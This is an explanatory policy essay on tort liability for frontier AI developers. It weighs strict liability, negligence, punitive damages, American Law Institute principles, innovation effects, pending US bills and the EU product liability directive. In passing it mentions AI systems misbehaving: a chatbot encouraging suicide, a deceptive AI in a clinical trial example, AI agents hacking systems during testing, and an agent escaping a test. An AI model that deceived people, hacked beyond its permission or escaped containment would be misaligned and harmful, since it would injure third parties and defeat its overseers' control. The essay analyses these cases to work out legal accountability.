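The developer would choose the basic regime under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence, provided that courts required only the advanced regime. But the comprehensive regime costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so a court making the usual cost comparison would require it. The developer would then choose the basic regime and accept the risk of bankruptcy, because it would otherwise have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $100 million. Ramakrishnan's figures therefore contradict his claim that negligence would also encourage the comprehensive regime.

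Assuming the comprehensive regime did not affect the chance of a suitable near miss, Weil's punitive damages could make that regime the cheapest choice here if the chance were 10%, but not if it were 5%. Ramakrishnan accepts that no form of tort liability gives developers enough reason to avoid harms this large.

### Strict liability for malfunctions

Ramakrishnan makes a large concession to plaintiffs injured by an AI system's plainly faulty behavior. Under what he calls a behavioral malfunction doctrine, a jury could find a developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness if, for example, its chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill himself. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or as a breach of clear public expectations about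 safety.

He is also open to making sellers strictly liable for such malfunctions under products liability. One obstacle is that a chatbot that encourages suicide usually has no manufacturing defect, since every copy of the model has the same tendency. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* blog page carries a short abstract, with no author named, of an article called *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. According to the abstract, the Restatement (Third) defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended, and so discards an older test based on what consumers expect. Reviving that test would allow strict liability when an AI system does something shocking, even if it works exactly as built.

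### Geistfeld's argument about insurance

Many tort scholars think AI is too opaque for most plaintiffs to prove negligence, so they favor strict enterprise liability, under which companies selling AI pay for the injuries it causes even if they were careful. Geistfeld objects that these scholars have ignored the cost of insurance. Many people already have health or disability insurance. If AI companies must insure against the same medical bills and lost wages, two insurers will charge for covering the same loss. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off unless it prevents enough injuries to make up for the extra cost.

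This argument is strongest for a company's customers, who would pay for its insurance through higher prices. A stranger injured by someone else's AI agent would pay little of that cost. The argument is also barely relevant to catastrophes, for which there is too little insurance, not too much.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will turn out to be exaggerated or unfounded. Existing policies cover some of this liability without mentioning AI, and they expect specialized policies to grow as cyber insurance did when it became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. This is a reason to expect insurance to be available, but it does not address Geistfeld's point about paying twice.

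### Liability or regulation

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (May 2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued that tort law should supplement regulation. It could fill the gap until legislatures acted, and afterwards give companies a reason to do more than the rules required. The three would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Weil replied in August 2024 that liability should be the centerpiece, with regulation for the problems it cannot address.

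Weil has the better argument on precautions that outsiders cannot observe, because neither a regulator nor a court applying negligence can require them. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that strict liability gives companies an especially clear incentive to take further precautions. But this advantage applies mainly to harms the company can pay for.

Neither side has a clear advantage on expertise. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that judges and juries cannot assess a developer's technical choices, and that many of the experts who could help have close ties to the industry. Weil answers that under strict liability courts don't have to decide what care was reasonable, and that regulators must estimate the risks earlier, with less information. But the punitive damages he proposes would require a jury to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, which is harder than judging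 whether a company tested its model properly.

Legislation has the advantage of speed, whether it regulates AI or sets liability rules. Tort cases can take years, and most settle before a court makes any new law. Weil agrees that court-made rules may come too late, and wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance. His plan would then have to get through a legislature, just as regulation does. Its remaining advantage over regulation is that lawmakers would not need to update a liability statute every time safety methods changed.

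In a September 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he considered regulation urgent, largely because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own models. A company that finds and records a danger may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff. A company may even prefer to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because victims would have more trouble tracing an attack to a published model than to one running on the company's servers. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to look for and disclose harms, but he doubts that any change to liability would be enough.

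### How an Institute text gains force

Nothing the Institute publishes is binding until a court or legislature adopts it. The strongest example of its influence is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which made commercial sellers strictly liable for physical harm from unreasonably dangerous defective products. Early drafts covered only food. In 1963 California's supreme court adopted strict liability for products generally, and the following year the Institute approved a version that did the same. Very few states had such a rule then, but most did within about 15 years.

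Principles may have less influence than a Restatement. Section 402A gave judges a short rule to adopt, backed by the authority of a Restatement and a trend in the cases. The Institute's Principles on software contracts, approved in 2009, have had little effect in the courts. Courts do not always follow Restatements either, and several states have kept the consumer expectations test despite the Restatement (Third).

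Business groups have also become suspicious of the Institute. On its *American Law Institute* page, the American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), which lobbies for limits on civil lawsuits, accuses the Institute of turning from scholarship to advocacy and proposing "novel liability expansion". ATRA is complaining about Restatements on consumer contracts and torts that, in its view, do more than restate the law, and it does not mention the AI project. The complaint fits Principles less well, since they are supposed to make recommendations, and the reporters have hardly campaigned for wider liability in their published work. Such opposition can still matter, as in 2018, when Ohio passed a law declaring that the Institute's Restatement on liability insurance was not the state's public policy.

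### What three possible recommendations would mean for Weil

The Institute could recommend a negligence rule with a high standard of care, including duties such as thorough testing, secure containment and not releasing a model whose remaining risks outweigh its benefits. This option would be closest to Ramakrishnan's article. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that US courts ask what practice is reasonable, not just what is common, so even voluntary safety standards can influence their decisions. A clear list of duties would make it easier to sue a developer that ignored them, but it would do little about the precautions that no one has discovered yet, which most concern Weil.

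Strict liability for malfunctions would give him more of what he wants. The deceptive AI system in his clinical trial example would surely count as malfunctioning, and its victims could recover damages without proving that the developer was careless. But a developer would not be strictly liable when a model did what a criminal asked. If the rule were part of products liability, it would not cover internal tests either.

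Treating frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous would give Weil nearly all the strict liability he has asked for, including liability for internal tests that cause physical harm. Judging by the reporters' articles, this is the least likely recommendation, though the advisers, the Council and the members could push for changes.

None of these recommendations would by itself make developers pay for catastrophes that did not happen. Weil's proposal would still require courts or legislatures to change the rules on punitive damages. The AI project may not cover punitive damages, since its launch announcement does not mention them and they would fit more naturally in the Institute's separate project on tort remedies. Compulsory insurance would require a statute. The Institute could recommend one, because Principles can address legislatures, but it has not said publicly whether it will.

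## Whether wider liability would chill innovation, and how proposed laws limit it

Legislatures would have to enact most of the changes Weil wants, and the usual objection there is that wider liability would deprive the country of useful AI. People who raise this objection may have quite different worries, about lost benefits, unpredictable damages awards, the effect on small firms or competition from foreign rivals.

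### Lost benefits and unpredictable awards

Economic research gives some support to Ramakrishnan's argument that developers would pay for all the harm while collecting only part of the benefit. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created. Suppose a coding model is worth $500 million to the world, earns its developer $100 million of that, and causes $150 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. The world is $350 million better off with the model, but under strict liability the developer would lose $50 million by releasing it.

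But the developer could charge more. If its customers receive most of the other $400 million, they should be willing to pay an extra $50 million, and competitors that owe damages for their own models could not easily undercut the new price. Most of the value in Nordhaus's estimate went to consumers, so his figure exaggerates the problem. The argument is stronger when the benefits go to people who pay nothing, such as the users of a free chatbot. If the model caused $600 million of harm, strict liability would rightly keep it off the market, while under negligence the developer could profit from it unless a court found the release itself unreasonable.

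Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, arguing in part that no developer can predict every use of its model. A "light-touch" framework for federal policy, summarized by The Fulcrum, would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and it warns Congress against open-ended liability. A company that cannot estimate what it will owe may hold back a product, even if the average cost would be modest, or make its model refuse all medical questions.

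But developers already face uncertainty. LawAI, a legal research institute, told senators that applying existing law to AI could produce inconsistent results and penalize the wrong actors. Under negligence, a developer has to guess what a jury will consider reasonable, and Axios notes that norms about reasonable AI safety practices are still emerging. Strict liability removes that guess, although the developer must still estimate the harm. Weil's punitive damages would add far more uncertainty, because one jury's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe could be ten times another's. Unpredictable awards are therefore a good reason to be careful with punitive damages, but a fairly weak reason to oppose strict liability for ordinary compensation.

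### Small firms, open weights and China

Li also expected the California bill to hurt universities and small companies most. Defending a lawsuit takes a much larger share of a startup's money than of Google's. But most small AI firms use other companies' models. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, accuses frontier developers of using contracts to push liability onto small firms that can hardly test or fix the underlying model. Those firms would gain if the law made the developer pay. A small firm that trains its own dangerous model may have too little reason to be careful, since bankruptcy would spare it from paying most of a large damages award.

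Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case. Their developers cannot monitor users or recall the models, and often earn too little from them to cover damages. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they improve transparency and help defenders, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Strict liability for everything strangers do with a model might deter any developer with money to lose almost as much as a ban would. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so competes with open models, doubts that they help defenders on balance. That open models cannot be recalled is also a reason to expect more harm from them, so a full exemption from liability would favor the models that are hardest to control.

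At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China, and Rick Scott made a similar argument (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). US courts could apply the same liability rules to a Chinese company that sells its models to Americans. But those rules would not help a plaintiff collect from a company with no US assets, and they would do little about Chinese models that Americans download for free. Liability could therefore put US open-weight developers at a real disadvantage. Any disadvantage to US companies that sell access to closed models would depend on how much liability slowed them down.

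### Evidence from manufacturing and medicine

Economists have studied this question in older industries. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared US manufacturers' research spending with their expected liability costs, which they estimated from insurance data. At average liability costs, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by about 15%. Companies seem to have responded to the threat of lawsuits partly by designing safer products. At very high liability costs, liability reduced research spending.

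The study supports ordinary liability for AI better than it supports Weil's punitive damages. Typical manufacturers in the sample faced costs that they could insure against and pass on to customers. A $10 billion punitive award against a firm with $20 billion would be far beyond such costs, and closer to the cases in which research fell. The study also cannot fully rule out that other differences between companies that faced many lawsuits and companies that faced few explain its results.

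In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo sought better evidence of cause and effect by studying US states that changed their laws to limit the malpractice liability of doctors and hospitals. Patenting of medical devices fell by about 14% on average, mostly among inventors in those states. The number of patents of the very highest quality did not seem to change. A likely explanation is that doctors who are less afraid of lawsuits have less reason to buy devices that make injuries rarer. Businesses that deploy AI agents might similarly buy more monitoring tools if they had to pay for their agents' mistakes. That is a reason to expect more safety products, but we can't infer much from it about whether developers would delay a more capable model.

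Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found a large chilling effect. Around 1990, thousands of patients sued over faulty jaw and breast implants. The main maker of the jaw implants went bankrupt, so plaintiffs turned to DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. DuPont won nearly all of these cases but spent far more on legal costs than it earned from the material. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared implants with other medical devices and found that implant patenting fell by 36%. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected most suppliers of implant materials from such suits.

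OpenAI is unlikely to abandon its models as DuPont abandoned implants, because the models are its business. But it could refuse to serve hospitals, or whichever customers attracted the most lawsuits. The implant study applies better to open-weight developers, since many give a model away and could stop. It also strongly supports exempting cloud providers and toolmakers from wider liability, because they supply parts of many AI systems but control few of them. All three studies measure research or patents, but none shows whether the lost inventions were worth more than the injuries avoided, or addresses a risk of harm too large for the defendant to pay for.

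### The administration's preference for existing law

The Trump administration also worries about holding back US developers, but it has embraced liability as an alternative to new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc).

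Taken literally, Bessent's remark describes strict liability, which existing law applies to AI developers only in limited cases. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is still legally unsettled whether an AI company must stop its models from contributing to harm, or whether users share the blame for the instructions they give. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds essential gaps in the law, especially for model developers.

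Hacking is the clearest example. Prosecutors using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, says he would not look to that law as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, disagrees. He thinks only the first company whose agents hacked a system could plausibly claim it didn't know they might.

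Paul Ohm of Georgetown University said at the September hearing that state tort law is flexible enough to cover new technologies, but he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. These positions are compatible because courts can adapt negligence to AI agents on their own, as Ramakrishnan wants, but are much less likely to adopt general strict liability without legislation. If Congress does nothing, developers will mostly face negligence claims, so they will face less liability than Bessent's remark suggests.

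### Bills that would narrow or widen liability

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models. A developer would be immune from civil suits over errors in that work if it published a model card (a summary of how it trained and tested the model) and the model's main instructions, and documented the model's known limitations. It would lose the protection if it failed to update these documents promptly. The bill gives no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct, and does not apply to self-driving vehicles, according to NBC News.

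The bill's approach resembles an existing rule for prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor. This approach makes most sense when the professional can check the AI's answer. A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, but a doctor cannot easily tell whether a model misreads one scan in a thousand. The bill would still remove little of the deterrent against catastrophes, because its protection applies when a professional uses AI to serve a client and would not cover, for example, an agent that escapes during a test.

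Other proposals would widen liability:

- Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), which would create a federal products liability claim for harm from AI.
- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It would amend the federal hacking law.
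- Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft, whose announcement Targeted News Service carried. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) explains in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The Future of Life Institute wrote its model bill for legislators to adopt.

| Proposal | Who is liable | For what harm | Standard | Status |
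|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers that substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Physical, property, financial, reputational and psychological harm | Negligence for design and warnings; strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects | Introduced September 2025; referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of AI agents | Damage or loss from hacking | Developers: no reasonable safeguards, if they knew or should have known the agent could hack. Operators: recklessness | Introduced by October 1, 2026 |
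| CLAIM Act | Developers of AI agents | Harm caused by their agents | Liable even with reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Strict liability | Model text, July 2026 |

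None of these had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse. Durbin did not run for reelection, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new lead sponsor.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* defines an AI system broadly enough to include a small shop's recommendation software, and it has no exemption for small developers. It limits liability by usually requiring plaintiffs to prove carelessness or a defect. For a defective design, they must normally show that a reasonable alternative was available, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The strict liability provision takes its main phrase, "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", from section 402A of the Restatement (Second). Because the provision applies to a product's condition when sold or distributed, it would probably not cover a purely internal test.

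Durbin and Hawley answer the innovation objection in the bill itself, arguing that unpredictable liability harms small businesses and that a federal standard would give developers certainty. Their summary for the Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, adds that the bill prescribes no particular steps, so companies remain free to innovate. But the bill would let states impose stronger protections, so developers could still face 50 sets of rules. According to the summary, it would also apply to harm that occurred before it passed. That would help past victims, but it would add to developers' costs without deterring anything, since the harm has already happened.

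The bill would bar foreign developers from deploying AI systems in the United States unless they name a US agent who can receive lawsuits. This would put them on a more equal footing with US developers, though it would be hard to enforce against someone who posts model weights online.

The AI Agent Accountability Act limits the burden on developers by covering only hacking and excusing those that install reasonable safeguards. It would fit the Hugging Face incident well because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and could hardly deny knowing about those skills. The dispute would be about the safeguards. The existing hacking law also counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss, so a victim would probably avoid the usual limits on negligence claims for financial harm. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison can deter managers even if their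 company could never pay for the damage, but it might also make them cautious about useful security research, especially if "should have known" is enough for a conviction.

The CLAIM Act would go furthest toward Weil's position on compensation, because it would hold developers liable even if they took reasonable care and would not require catastrophic harm. Its focus on agents makes sense because an agent's developer chooses how much it can do without asking, and customers get little benefit from break-ins they did not request. But agents are becoming a large part of the industry, so limiting liability to them may not reduce the effect on innovation by much.

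According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some states are considering safe harbors, which protect companies that follow a recognized risk framework. A safe harbor makes liability more predictable but weakens the incentive to look for precautions that the framework does not yet include.

### What the catastrophe threshold leaves out

The Future of Life Institute's model bill has the most explicit limits on liability. It exempts deployers, universities and cloud providers, and voids contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. Developers of open-weight models would be strictly liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, and only for five years after release. The bill's computing threshold excludes nearly all small firms, but it will become a less reliable indicator of danger as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing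 power.

The harm threshold would leave most near misses out of the strict liability rule. In the earlier example of a system that could cause a $100 million incident or a $10 trillion catastrophe, the model bill would not cover the smaller incident if it damaged only property. It would cover the catastrophe, but the developer could pay only $20 billion of the damages. Strict liability would therefore matter most for disasters that cause between about $1 billion and $20 billion in damages, which the developer could pay in full.

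Victims of smaller incidents could still sue under existing law, which the bill leaves in place. Two details also make the threshold easier to meet than it looks. A disruption of critical infrastructure need only be "significant", so a power failure that hurt nobody might qualify. The bill covers harm over any 12-month period as well as in single events. If courts allowed plaintiffs to add up separate deaths, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could reach 100 deaths in a year without any single disaster.

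Removing the harm threshold would not solve the problem on its own. Under a rule like the CLAIM Act's, the developer in the example would expect to pay another $1 million for the smaller incident, which has a 1% chance of happening. That is far less than the $99.8 million missing from its expected payment for the catastrophe. To collect the missing money, a legislature would have to add something like Weil's punitive damages, which would mean accepting much more of the uncertainty that worries opponents.

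### Europe as a comparison

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence. It can also do so if the plaintiff shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects hobbyists and many researchers without exempting every company that publishes a model.

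It is milder than Weil's proposal. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it, and it provides no punitive damages. In most cases a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense would excuse some of the failures that Weil most wants developers to pay for.

The directive could still provide some evidence about whether liability chills innovation. The largest developers sell the same models in Europe and the United States, so they are unlikely to stop building a model because of European law alone. Any effect would be easier to see in delayed European releases, features missing there, or higher insurance prices. Researchers would have to separate these effects from those of the EU's AI Act, whose rules are taking effect over the same period.
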